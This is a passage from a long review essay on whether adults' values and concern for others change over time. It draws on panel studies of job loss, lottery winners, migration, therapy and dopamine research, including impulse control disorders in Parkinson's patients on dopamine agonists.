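Two further checks supported the same conclusion. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds through thinking or discussion, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were not clearly more likely to change their ratings, but one of those tests was quite unreliable, so the second check is weaker evidence than the first.

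This resembles the settled dispositions model. The one-week correlation of 0.66 also gives a rough ceiling for longer studies. If nobody's values change within a week, 0.66 is about the reliability of a single dilemma. A correlation of 0.60 after ten years would then mean a true stability of about 0.91, or 0.99 a year, which is very little change. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of only one earlier study that had addressed the question directly, and it also retested people after a short time. Their own results can't show whether the baselines move over decades.

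A reversal also needn't mean that how much someone cares about others has changed, even for a week. Both sides of these dilemmas appeal to concern for others, since five people will die unless someone else is killed to save them. A person who cares steadily about both the five and the one may give opposite answers a week apart. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong considered whether such conflicts make dilemmas unusually unstable, but found similar retest correlations for other moral questionnaires, including ones that ask for agreement with general statements.

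### Moral foundations and political loyalties

The best-known of those questionnaires comes from moral foundations theory, which says that people judge right and wrong through a few inborn intuitions. The original five concern care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals rely mostly on the first two, while conservatives give more equal weight to all five. If these intuitions underlie people's political views, they should be at least as stable as those views.

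*Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (Smith, Alford and colleagues, 2017) measured the moral-foundation scores of Australian twins in two surveys about two years apart. The twins' scores changed considerably between the surveys, and these changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes.

In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt, one of the theory's founders, replied that the first survey had barely measured the foundations. The survey used two questions per foundation, whereas the standard questionnaire uses six and the shortest version Haidt endorses uses four. Haidt compared the study to judging whether two mountains change shape by photographing one twice and asking an eight-year-old to draw the other twice.

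Haidt's figures show how much this could matter. In answers from 28,596 people, the two-question scales had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the four-question ones. When reliability differs between two dates, the highest correlation that a frozen population can show is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

√(0.53 × 0.71) ≈ 0.61

Smith and colleagues measured political ideology with 23 questions. If that scale had a reliability of 0.9 on both dates and nobody's ideology had changed, scores from the two dates would correlate at 0.9. Ideology would then look far more stable than moral intuitions, even if nobody's moral intuitions had changed either.

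Smith and colleagues had checked their two-question scales against the four-question versions and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.88. Haidt pointed out that the longer versions included the same two questions, which guaranteed some correlation. To see how much, he generated four columns of random digits, correlated the average of the first two with the average of all four, and got 0.74.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, addressed these objections using three panels from two countries. According to Penn State, these included more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, over 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online. Political attitudes were again more stable than moral-foundation scores, and they predicted later moral-foundation scores two or three times better than those scores predicted later political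 attitudes. The researchers found no sign that poor measurement explained the earlier result.

This weakens Haidt's defence but doesn't refute it. Even the full questionnaire had an average reliability of only 0.74 in Haidt's data, so noise could still explain part of the gap. Haidt also suggests that ideology is a public identity, which a person's community and life story help to keep stable. That explanation would still apply if the measurements were better. On this view, someone who travels in a poor country may come home more compassionate and still vote as before. If so, the long persistence of party loyalties among American voters is weaker evidence than it might seem that their concern for others has settled.

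Politics seems less dominant in Dutch evidence on broader values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) followed 1,044 people from 2008 to 2020 and compared changes in their values with changes in their attitudes to euthanasia, income equality, marriage and foreigners. Values and attitudes influenced each other, though values seemed to have somewhat more influence. All these effects were small because neither changed much.

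Even a large shock may leave average moral-foundation scores unchanged. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement*, had surveyed several hundred Americans shortly before the pandemic and questioned 237 of them again in the spring of 2020. Moral foundations theory holds that concern for purity evolved as a defence against disease, so it was the most likely to rise. It did not rise, even among the people who felt most threatened. At most, the average could have risen by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. Some individuals' scores may still have moved in opposite directions, and most of the sample answered only a few of the standard questions.

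### From answers to conduct

All these studies rely on what people say about themselves or about imaginary cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention a common complaint about dilemmas, that participants don't take them seriously enough to respond as they would in real life. Ratings of values have a different weakness, which is that people can call every good thing important without giving anything up.

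One remedy is to make people choose quickly. In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024), Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues had 75 students in Britain make 160 rapid choices, such as whether it is worse to be cruel or selfish. They compared each student's choices with their questionnaire answers. The two methods put about three quarters of the pairs of moral foundations in the same order. For some students the orders matched perfectly, and for others they were nearly opposite.

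For care, the correlation between questionnaire and choices was 0.47. This understates the match, because the care questions had a reliability of only 0.38 in this group, which would limit the correlation to about 0.62 even if the choices contained no error. In further experiments, neither a distracting mental task nor alcohol changed how well the choices matched the questionnaire, so the questionnaire probably measures more than careful self-presentation. However, the choices were between two phrases on a screen, which is very different from actually helping someone.

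Researchers use economic games to measure concern for others in money. In a typical game, four players each receive £10 and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally. For every £1 a player contributes, that player gets back 50p and the other three share £1.50. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing, so contributions show that people have some other motive, although it may be fairness or a wish to look good rather than care.

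People's behaviour in such games is somewhat related to what they say. Claessens, Sibley and colleagues describe the links between cooperation in games and political ideology as robust, but those links come from measuring people once, so they can't show which one influences the other. Claessens and colleagues therefore followed New Zealanders over time. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues also cite studies that connect moral-foundation scores with giving to charity.

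The more useful evidence for stability comes from watching the same people make costly choices years apart. In *Social Preferences Are Stable over Long Periods of Time*, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014) measured how much the same people in rural Vietnam contributed to public goods, including a local bridge, several times between 2005 and 2011. People who gave more at first tended to give more later, and the researchers concluded that these people's concern for the common good had been stable.

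This supports the surveys, since nobody can keep up a generous self-image in such a study without giving money away. But six years is a small part of an adult life, and how much people give also depends on things other than how much they care. A player who expects the others to keep their money may give less without caring any less. People can keep donating to a charity by standing order after they stop caring about its cause, or halve their donations after having a baby while caring as much as before. A villager who gave generously in both 2005 and 2011 may have cared just as much the second time, or may have given because the neighbours would still notice a smaller gift.

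## When an adult's rewards change, do the adult's values change?

The Vietnamese villagers still had neighbours who could notice their generosity in 2011, so that study can't show whether generous people would have kept giving if nobody approved of it any more. Testing this requires adults whose rewards change and stay changed, preferably through luck rather than choice. The closest studies have followed people who lost jobs, won lotteries, moved abroad or went into therapy.

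The learning rule v(new) = v + a(r − v) gives a rough idea of what to look for. Suppose someone's concern for strangers, v, is 0.5, and the level their rewards support, r, jumps from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Learning rate a | v after 1 year of the new rewards | v a year later, if the old rewards return | v after 10 years, if the new rewards continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.53 |
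| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

If a shift disappears when the old rewards return, that doesn't prove the person has stopped learning. A very fast learner would behave this way, but so would someone whose values never changed. For example, a man who has always put his family's security first may oppose unemployment benefits while he has a job and support them once he loses it. He has only changed his view of what keeps his family secure. One way to tell him apart from the fast learner is to check whether he also changes attitudes that his new situation gives him no selfish reason to change.

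### Losing a job

Margalit (2013), in *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, surveyed a national sample of Americans four times between July 2007 and March 2011 and compared how views changed among people who lost their jobs and people who didn't. Losing a job raised the probability of supporting more welfare spending by 22 to 25 percentage points. A large drop in household income had a much smaller effect. Over the same period, the rest of the public became less supportive of welfare spending.

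Republicans and Independents moved most. Democrats moved little, and this was only partly because many already supported more spending.

The shift was also narrow, since the views of people who had lost their jobs did not change in the same way on global warming or cultural values. When they found work again, their support for welfare spending fell. Margalit also describes a working paper by Linna Marten, who found much the same in a Swedish panel, where people who had recently found new jobs held views similar to those of people who had never lost a job.

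People who lose their jobs lose income, but they may also learn how easily a competent worker can become unemployed, or how little unemployment benefits buy. Those lessons are still true once they find new work, so the shift should have lasted longer if information had caused most of it, although people may stop thinking about what they learned. The remaining explanations are self-interest and very fast learning, and the lack of change on other subjects favours self-interest. The evidence would be stronger if Margalit had also asked about help for people whose troubles the job losers didn't share, such as disabled children.

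*COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola, 2024) reports that support for giving the unemployed a decent standard of living rose temporarily among workers in Germany at the start of the pandemic. It rose more among those who lost their jobs. Workers who kept their jobs may have sympathised with the unemployed or feared losing their own jobs.

In *How do Economic Circumstances Determine Preferences?* (2017), O'Grady argues that people's long-run preferences come mainly from their families and first years at work, and that only a large change in circumstances gives people enough information and motivation to revise them. O'Grady tested this on Swiss panel data, and according to the summary in PoliSciData's *Economic Hardship Doesn't Shift Preferences*, views on redistribution stayed stable even through major economic shocks. This seems to contradict the finding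 above, but they can both be right if the effect of losing a job lasts about as long as the unemployment. A long panel would then mostly survey people before or after the shift.

### Winning a lottery

Some people are more likely to lose their jobs than others, and most who do find another fairly soon. A lottery prize is a better test because chance alone decides who wins among people with the same tickets, and the money can last for years.

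Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000. Winners of larger prizes were more hostile to estate taxes than winners of smaller ones, and slightly more hostile to redistribution. But the money had little effect on their broader views about economic inequality or about whether the government should provide social insurance. The effects on three of four general questions ran in the unexpected direction, according to a passage from the paper that Econlib quotes.

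Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, found a more striking effect among lottery winners in an annual British panel. They compared the same people's views across years in which they had won something. On a scale from 1 (very strong support for Labour) to 7 (very strong support for the Conservatives), people stood about 0.13 points (roughly 0.09 standard deviations) further right after winning £500 or more than after winning less than £100. Among people who had not supported the Conservatives a year earlier, nearly 18% of those who won £500 or more switched to them, compared with 13% of those who won nothing. The effect was mostly among men.

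This result is hard to interpret. Being a Conservative one year did not predict a bigger win the next, so political views probably don't affect winnings. But the panel had only 541 wins of £500 or more and no record of how many tickets anyone bought. And £500 hardly changes which party's policies are good for someone. A win that small might improve people's mood or make them feel that the world is fair, but those feelings could pass in a month. The political answers come from the same year as the win, so we can't tell from them whether anyone stayed on the right.

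The best evidence comes from *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. The researchers compared people who had the same chance of a prize but won different amounts, sometimes nothing. Sweden's statistics office sent the questionnaire without mentioning lotteries, so few respondents can have guessed why they received it.

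| Outcome | Effect per $100,000 won (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | +0.044 | 0.016 |
| Placing oneself on the political right | +0.022 | 0.015 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | 0.016 |
| Belief that hard work brings success | −0.028 | 0.018 |
| Moral views that suit the rich | +0.005 | 0.015 |

Only the first effect is clearly different from zero. It came from increased opposition to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, especially the wealth tax. The wealth tax that Sweden had abolished could have cost the winner of a $100,000 prize about $800 a year. Winners did not become clearly more opposed to the tax on capital income, which would have cost them less than half as much.

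The effect also seems to fade as winners' taxable wealth shrinks. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that a prize of $100,000 raised opposition to capital taxes by 0.108 standard deviations at first, and by less with each year since the win. Over time, winners spent their money or put it into things that a wealth tax would miss. When the researchers counted only the taxable wealth that winners probably still had, the effect was 0.113 standard deviations per $100,000, almost the same as the estimate for a fresh prize. We would expect this if people oppose a tax in proportion to what it would cost them now. However, the fading is uncertain. If the effect did not fade, chance would still produce a trend at least this strong about 9% of the time, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

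Swedes with an extra $10,000 of annual income are 0.062 standard deviations more opposed to redistribution. If the money itself caused this, a prize worth $10,000 a year should have a similar effect, but the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.002). Richer people's opposition to redistribution therefore probably comes more from something else about them, such as their upbringing or work.

A broader shift may still exist but be too small to detect. Across the survey's policy questions, prizes tended to move people's answers in the direction expected of someone who dislikes wealth taxes. When the researchers left out the questions about taxes on capital, this tendency was weaker and could easily have been due to chance.

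The survey also gives some evidence about the learning rate for moral values. It measured these values with seven questions about whether various kinds of behaviour are defensible. The hypothesis was that people who became rich might be more lenient towards pleasures they could now afford. A prize of $400,000 is roughly equivalent to giving a nurse a doctor's pay for twenty years. The plausible range for the effect of a prize that size is −0.10 to +0.14 standard deviations.

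Suppose winning this much money raises the leniency that a person's rewards support by 0.5 standard deviations. With a learning rate of 0.1, winners should be 0.36 standard deviations more lenient after twelve years, which is well outside the range. With a rate of 0.01, they should be 0.06 standard deviations more lenient, which is well within it. But if the money raises the supported level by only 0.1 standard deviations, both rates fit the result. The smaller figure may well be nearer the truth, because rich people's friends also disapprove of lying and admire kindness. The result therefore counts against fairly fast updating only if wealth greatly changes the rewards for behaving well.

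### Getting richer over twenty-five years

A prize brings money without the new colleagues, habits and responsibilities that usually come with it. In *The Political Impact of Economic Change*, Bartels and Cramer (2018) studied ordinary income gains, using the panel of American students from the class of 1965 that Jennings and Stoker had analysed. They followed the panel from their mid-twenties in 1973 to about fifty in 1997. White respondents whose incomes rose by more than the average became 14 percentage points more Republican, compared with 2 points for those whose incomes rose less or fell.

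These people's incomes weren't randomly assigned, so an ambitious person might both earn more and come to like the Republicans without one causing the other. Family background is less of a worry than one might expect, because the background characteristics Bartels and Cramer measured explained only about 6% of the differences in income at fifty. Because they looked at changes, a person's lasting political leanings can't explain the result unless those leanings also affected the direction of change.

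The Swedish lottery results don't rule out an effect of money on people's left–right political position. When the prizes are converted into yearly income, the estimated effect is 0.037 standard deviations for every $10,000 a year. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the corresponding 0.056 difference between richer and poorer Swedes.

If rising incomes did make these Americans more Republican, the new rewards had lasted long enough that the effects of slow learning should be visible. But a well-paid fifty-year-old could also vote Republican to pay lower taxes, without any change in values. To tell whether their values had changed, researchers would have to follow them after they lost the money and ask about more than their party.

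The Vietnam draft lottery is a better example of a change that outlasted its cause. In December 1969, the American government drew lots to decide which young men it would call up first for the war. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men in the same class of 1965 by draft number. Those with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than those with safe numbers, whether or not they served. Traces of the difference remained in the 1990s, twenty years after anyone had been at risk of the draft.

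That is hard to explain as self-interest alone, and it looks like a real change in their views. But the draft was a far greater threat than a tax bill, and these men were about twenty-two when the government drew the numbers, near the age when Ghitza and colleagues found that political events have the strongest lasting effect. No draft has threatened fifty-year-olds in the same way, so we don't know whether they would have reacted similarly.

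### Recessions, Brexit and refugees

Some shocks reach almost everyone, including settled adults. In *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes*, Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) used nine panels from the United States and Europe that together covered the 2008 recession, the Brexit referendum and the arrival of large numbers of refugees in 2015. Most earlier research had assumed that attitudes to immigration respond to such events, and about three quarters of the 97 articles they reviewed treated the attitudes as flexible.

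They were very stable. When Kustov and colleagues averaged several questions to reduce measurement error, people's first and last scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81.

| Panel | Years | Correlation, several questions averaged | Correlation, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2008–2017 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Britain | 2014–2017 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| United States (congressional election study) | 2010–2014 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
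| United States (Voter Study Group) | 2011–2018 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 2014–2017 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

In the Netherlands, 58% of people gave the same answer to a question in 2009 as they had in 2008, and 50% still gave it in 2017. During those years, Dutch unemployment rose from under 3% to over 7% and fell again. Average answers barely moved either, so the high correlations don't hide a shift across the whole population. When a shock changed people's answers, they soon returned to their usual position. Young people changed more than older ones.

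People could still have been learning even though the correlation over nine years was 0.72. If the averaged Dutch scores had a reliability of 0.85, the true stability would be about 0.98 a year, close to the figure implied by Leijen and colleagues' data on Dutch adults' values.

People's rewards also may not have changed much. During the referendum campaign, British newspapers tripled their coverage of immigration, and most of it was negative. But a retired teacher in Norwich could read all of it without gaining or losing anything. The referendum gave people like that new information and arguments, but their attitudes stayed stable. Kustov and colleagues cite seven experiments in which correcting people's mistaken ideas about the number of immigrants did not change their views on policy. They also cite an experiment that changed people's surroundings by repeatedly putting members of another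 ethnic group on commuters' trains. This had a small effect on the commuters' attitudes, and the effect had mostly worn off after ten days.

Concern for other people seems to have been just as steady through the recession. In *The Impact of the Great Recession on Values, Attitudes and Well-Being*, Reeskens and Vandecasteele (2021) analysed surveys from 24 European countries between 2008 and 2016. Each survey had different respondents, so the researchers grouped people by country, sex, education and decade of birth, and followed the group averages. They checked whether a group's values changed when more of its members fell into the poorest fifth of the population.

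The main measure of concern for others combined benevolence and universalism. In the youngest groups, aged 25 to 34 in 2008, it rose by a negligible 0.0002 points on a six-point scale for each percentage-point increase in the share of members in the poorest fifth. Even if the whole effect came from the people who became poor, their scores would have changed by only about 0.02 points each, with a plausible range from −0.12 to +0.16. The effect was not clearly different in the older groups.

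Groups that got poorer came to value security, conformity and tradition slightly less, and novelty and independence slightly more. Reeskens and Vandecasteele thought a crisis might do the opposite, and Hanel and colleagues cite evidence that the crisis made young Europeans care more about security and tradition. These effects are too small and inconsistent to be a good basis for saying that hardship changes values. The group averages could also hide individual changes in opposite directions.

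### New surroundings and the people who choose them

How much adults care about others probably depends more on who is around them than on money. People who move to a city, join the police or go to university get new companions, who approve of different things. But they usually chose to go, often because they already shared the values of the people there, so it is hard to tell whether their new companions changed their values.

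Graduates and city dwellers tend to be friendlier to immigration, and much of the difference seems to arise because people who already hold friendlier views are more likely to get a degree or move to a city. Kustov and colleagues cite panel evidence that people's views on immigration stay much the same when they receive more education (Lancee and Sarrasin, 2015) and when they move to a cosmopolitan city (Maxwell, 2019).

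Anat Bardi and colleagues examined the same question for values in *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014). They followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three cases, people's values already suited their new setting before it had had much time to influence them. The migrants' values then changed more than those of the other groups. Bardi and colleagues suggest that this is because migration changes so much of a person's life at once, while a police recruit still has the same family and friends.

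Like the Bennington women who married liberals, these people had picked surroundings that rewarded what they already valued. If a police recruit's values don't change, that is therefore weak evidence that values are fixed. It would be a better test to study someone who ends up among people with quite different values.

Migrants offer a closer test of whether values change with rewards. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues questioned people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. In *Personal Values Before and After Migration* (2011), the migrants gave more importance to universalism and security after the move, and less to power and achievement. But by the follow-up reported in *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013), their values had moved back towards what they had been in Russia.

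The rebound is hard to explain with a simple version of the learning rule. The migrants were still living in Finland, so if their new surroundings had caused the first change, it should have continued or at least held. Temporary departures from a fixed baseline explain the rebound better. But the rewards may also be different just after arrival. A newcomer who relies on strangers and is hopeful about the country may have good reason to value universalism and security for a year or two, and less reason later. If so, the migrants' values followed their rewards in both directions. It is difficult to choose between these explanations without a comparison group of similar people who stayed in Russia.

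University has a more lasting effect, though on younger people. Miloš Broćić and Andrew Miles followed young Americans from adolescence into their twenties in *College and the "Culture War"* (2021). Higher education made most students more concerned about others and less concerned about social order. It also made them less inclined to moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the person or the culture. Critics of universities usually expect the opposite. The effects were strongest for graduate students and people who studied the humanities, arts or social sciences.

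The largest effect was only about 0.2 standard deviations. Broćić and Miles could control for the students' attitudes as teenagers, but not for everything else that leads a person to graduate school. Students also get new information and new approval at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A seminar on poverty, for example, teaches facts about poverty and puts students among people who approve of caring about it. Newcomb had the same problem at Bennington in the 1930s.

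### Life events, therapy and coaching

Most adults never emigrate, but nearly all go through events that change their daily rewards, such as a marriage, a first job or a divorce. Riedl (2023) identified such events from official registers rather than from what people remembered or chose to report. Participants described themselves and also made decisions with real money at stake. The events had some short-run effects on their economic preferences, including their willingness to take risks and to wait for a larger reward.

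*Life Events and Personality Change* (2024), a meta-analysis by Janina Bühler and colleagues, combined longitudinal studies of events in love and work. On average, personality traits changed only slightly with these events. But the same event can have different rewards for different people, as when divorce is a relief for one person and a disaster for another, so larger changes in opposite directions may partly cancel out in the average.

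Deliberate attempts to change people have had much larger effects. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Brent Roberts and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of psychotherapy and other clinical treatment. Traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations over treatments that lasted 24 weeks on average, compared with about half a standard deviation over fifty years among the Americans whom Damian and colleagues retested. Some of the studies had no untreated comparison group, but the studies with one gave similar results. The changes were still present at later follow-ups.

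That is good evidence that adults can still change. It is weaker evidence about values, because by far the clearest change was in emotional stability. People usually enter therapy at a bad time, so some may have been returning to their normal selves. And a woman who recovers from an anxiety disorder may love her children as much as before, but now be able to take them to the beach.

The effects of therapy persist even though the therapist's encouragement ends. If that encouragement were the only reward, a very fast learner's old habits should soon return. But being less anxious has rewards of its own, which continue after the last appointment. Therapy may help people begin to change, after which the rewards of ordinary life sustain the change.

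Mirjam Stieger and colleagues tested coaching on people who weren't patients in *Changing Personality Traits With the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (2021). Each of the 1,523 adults picked a trait they wanted to change, and a smartphone app coached them for three months with exercises and daily messages. The researchers randomly assigned some to start at once and others to wait a month first. Those who started at once changed more during that month than those who waited.

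Over the whole programme, people who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and people who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58. They had a motive to think that three months of effort had worked, but their friends, relatives and partners also reported an increase, of 0.35 standard deviations. These observers saw no clear decrease in people who wanted less of a trait. The changes lasted at least three months after the coaching stopped, though there was no untreated group to compare with by then, because everyone in the waiting group got the app after a month.

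These people had asked to change. Someone who wants to be more conscientious presumably already cares about what conscientiousness is good for, such as a career or keeping promises to friends, and the app helped them act on that. A much harder test would be whether three months of rewards could make people care about strangers when they don't already and don't wish to, but ethics committees would probably be reluctant to approve it.

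### One learning rate or several?

No single learning rate fits all of these findings. Support for welfare spending rose by over 20 percentage points among Americans who lost their jobs, then largely fell back, which would take a rate nearer 0.8 than 0.1. If concern for others changed at that rate, recessions and moving to a new country should change it considerably, but they seem to have changed it only slightly or for a short time. The simplest explanation is that the people who lost their jobs still wanted roughly what they had always wanted, and welfare spending had become a better way to get it.

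Fixed values would explain most of the findings about people over thirty. They don't so easily explain why many adults came to support same-sex marriage and kept supporting it, unless those people were applying a value they already held. The studies also can't rule out slow updating, since few could have detected a learning rate of 0.01.

If the rewards for caring really did change, a fairly fast rate, such as 0.1, would have produced larger changes than researchers have found. But those rewards may not have changed much, because a lottery prize or a spell of unemployment changes how much money people have, while their families and friends go on approving of much the same conduct. We lack a study in which chance puts settled adults among people who reward kindness much more, or much less, than their old companions did, and in which they stay there for ten years. The result could be surprising,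 as the findings on men who drew low draft numbers were.

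## Do adults stay the same because learning stops or because their surroundings do not change?

The rule v(new) = v + a(r − v) allows several explanations for why adults' values change so little. The learning rate a may fall close to zero as the brain matures. Or a may stay fairly high while the reward r hardly changes, because people keep the same partners, jobs and friends. People's values may also affect what they find rewarding, so a generous person enjoys giving even when nobody notices. All of these could be partly true, but they make different predictions about what happens when an adult's life changes.

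### Critical periods

A critical period is a stretch of development in which some kind of experience has large and lasting effects that it doesn't have later. The clearest examples come from vision. In the 1960s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in newborn kittens. When they opened it a few months later, the eye was healthy, but hardly any cells in the visual part of the cortex responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

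Critical periods end partly because the brain develops limits on change. Cells that inhibit their neighbours mature, and a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around many of them, making their connections harder to rearrange. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues loosened these limits in adult rats by injecting the visual cortex with an enzyme that breaks down the nets. When one eye was then closed, cells in the visual cortex shifted their responses towards the open eye, as they do in young animals.

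Nobody has found a critical period for human values. The closest result I know of comes from mice. In 2019, Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues housed mice with companions on one kind of bedding and alone on another, then let them choose between the two. Adolescent mice came to prefer the bedding they had shared with companions, but adults did not. For at least two weeks after a single dose of MDMA, adults could learn the preference again. If people are similar, adults may be slower than teenagers to learn new sources of social pleasure, though a preference for bedding is very different from a value such as concern for strangers.

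Byrnes's *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* compares plasticity to the variables in a computer program, each of which changes under its own conditions. If the brain is like that, the end of a critical period in the visual cortex is weak evidence that the circuits that learn from reward also stop changing.

Some psychologists, including Schimmack, expect personality development to end naturally at some age. *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) explains McCrae and Costa's comparison of personality to height. Growth spurts change how teenagers rank by height, so the tallest child at twelve may be average at sixteen, but adults' rankings rarely change. Although people need food to grow tall, genes largely determine the course of growth when there is enough to eat.

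Several findings about adults are hard to reconcile with a general loss of plasticity. Six months of therapy changed their emotional stability, people of all ages moved towards supporting same-sex marriage, and in Australia people's rank order on personality traits became less stable after fifty. Perhaps only some dispositions become fixed, so that anxiety stays open to change while concern for strangers doesn't, but no known mechanism predicts this.

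### Learning from surprises

Reward learning depends on the difference between what happens and what the brain predicted. Suppose a man tries a new café. From his experience of other cafés, he expects the coffee to give him a pleasure of 4 out of 10, but it gives him 8. Then

prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

new prediction = old prediction + α × prediction error

where α (alpha) is the learning rate for each experience. If α is 0.25, the error of 4 raises his prediction to 5. On his second visit the error is 3, and the prediction rises to 5.75. After many visits he expects 8 and gets 8, so the error is zero and his prediction stops changing, although α is still 0.25. If the café then switches to cheaper beans and the coffee is worth only 5, the error is −3 and his prediction starts to fall.

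Dopamine cells seem to signal errors of this kind. In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in the 1990s, a monkey's dopamine cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired in response to the light instead of the juice. If the juice then did not arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate.

These equations describe how good something will be, not how much a person cares about it. But they suggest why someone who has spent twenty years in the same job and marriage may have little left to learn from, even if they can still learn as well as before.

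That capacity seems to decline somewhat with age. The brain has fewer dopamine receptors in old age, and older people tend to be worse at learning which choices bring rewards. In 2013, Rumana Chowdhury and colleagues scanned healthy older adults while they chose between pictures that paid out money with different probabilities. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives many dopamine signals, reflected the reward they got but did not properly reflect the reward they should have expected. The drug L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, partly reversed the loss in some participants, raising their learning rates and winnings to the level of young adults.

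Someone who learns more slowly in an hour-long experiment may learn almost as much over a decade. Ten repetitions close 89% of the gap between predicted and actual reward when the learning rate α is 0.2, but only 65% when it is 0.1. Fifty repetitions close more than 99% of the gap at either rate, and someone who sees the same colleagues every weekday reaches fifty in ten weeks. Ageing would have to reduce α by far more than half to explain why values hardly change over twenty years.

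### Drugs that change what adults want

Addiction gives adults strong new motives. Nicotine, cocaine and heroin all raise dopamine, so the brain may register a dose as better than predicted even when it was no better than the last one. The neuroscientist David Redish modeled this in 2004. In the café example, the prediction error shrinks to zero. But if a drug keeps every error at 1 or more, with α at 0.25 the predicted reward rises by at least 0.25 with each dose and never levels off. Real cravings don't grow without limit, so the model can be only part of the explanation.

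An adult can also live for decades near a powerful reward without being changed by it. Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that whether someone takes cocaine depends on how appealing the thought of taking it is at that moment, not on how rewarding it would be. A woman who finds the thought repellent never takes it, so her brain never learns to want it, although it still could.

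Many people who become addicted start young, so addiction is imperfect evidence about settled adults. Parkinson's disease provides better evidence because most patients are past middle age and start taking drugs that act on dopamine to treat their trouble moving, not to seek pleasure. The disease kills cells that make dopamine, so doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then develop impulse control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

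*Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 recently diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients and compared those taking dopamine agonists with those who weren't, according to the medical news site MDedge.

| Behaviour | Untreated patients | Healthy people | Patients on dopamine agonists | Patients not on them |
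|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.2% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Buying | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Eating | 7.1% | 10.5% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any | 18.5% | 20.3% | 17% | 7% |

The two studies used different criteria, so comparisons between them mean little. The "any" figures for untreated patients and healthy people also include symptoms such as excessive absorption in hobbies. Within the studies, the disease alone made no detectable difference, while patients on the drugs had two to three times the odds of a disorder.

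Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the patients who took them may have been different to begin with. Following patients over time helps with this. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) followed 411 patients (the number is from MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*) and reports that about 46% developed a disorder within five years. The disorders were about four times as common among patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist, though the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.8 to 10. They were more common with higher doses and longer use, and they gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, also found most of these behaviours more often in current users than in former users. Together,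 these findings are good evidence that the drugs cause the change.

Estimates of how many patients have impulse control disorders ranged from 2.6% to 34.8% in the research that Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* found symptoms in 42 of 90 Brazilian patients. Some questionnaires count mild symptoms, while others count only serious ones.

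The drugs may work by weakening the effect of disappointment. Dopamine normally dips when a bet loses, but an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors. Suppose a slot machine costs £5 a go and pays out £10 a third of the time. Someone who learns equally from wins and losses will come to expect about £3.30 a go and lose interest. If losses have only a fifth of their usual effect, the expected payout settles at about £7.10, so playing seems worth the £5. A 2004 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues supports this explanation. Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off it learned better from bad outcomes.

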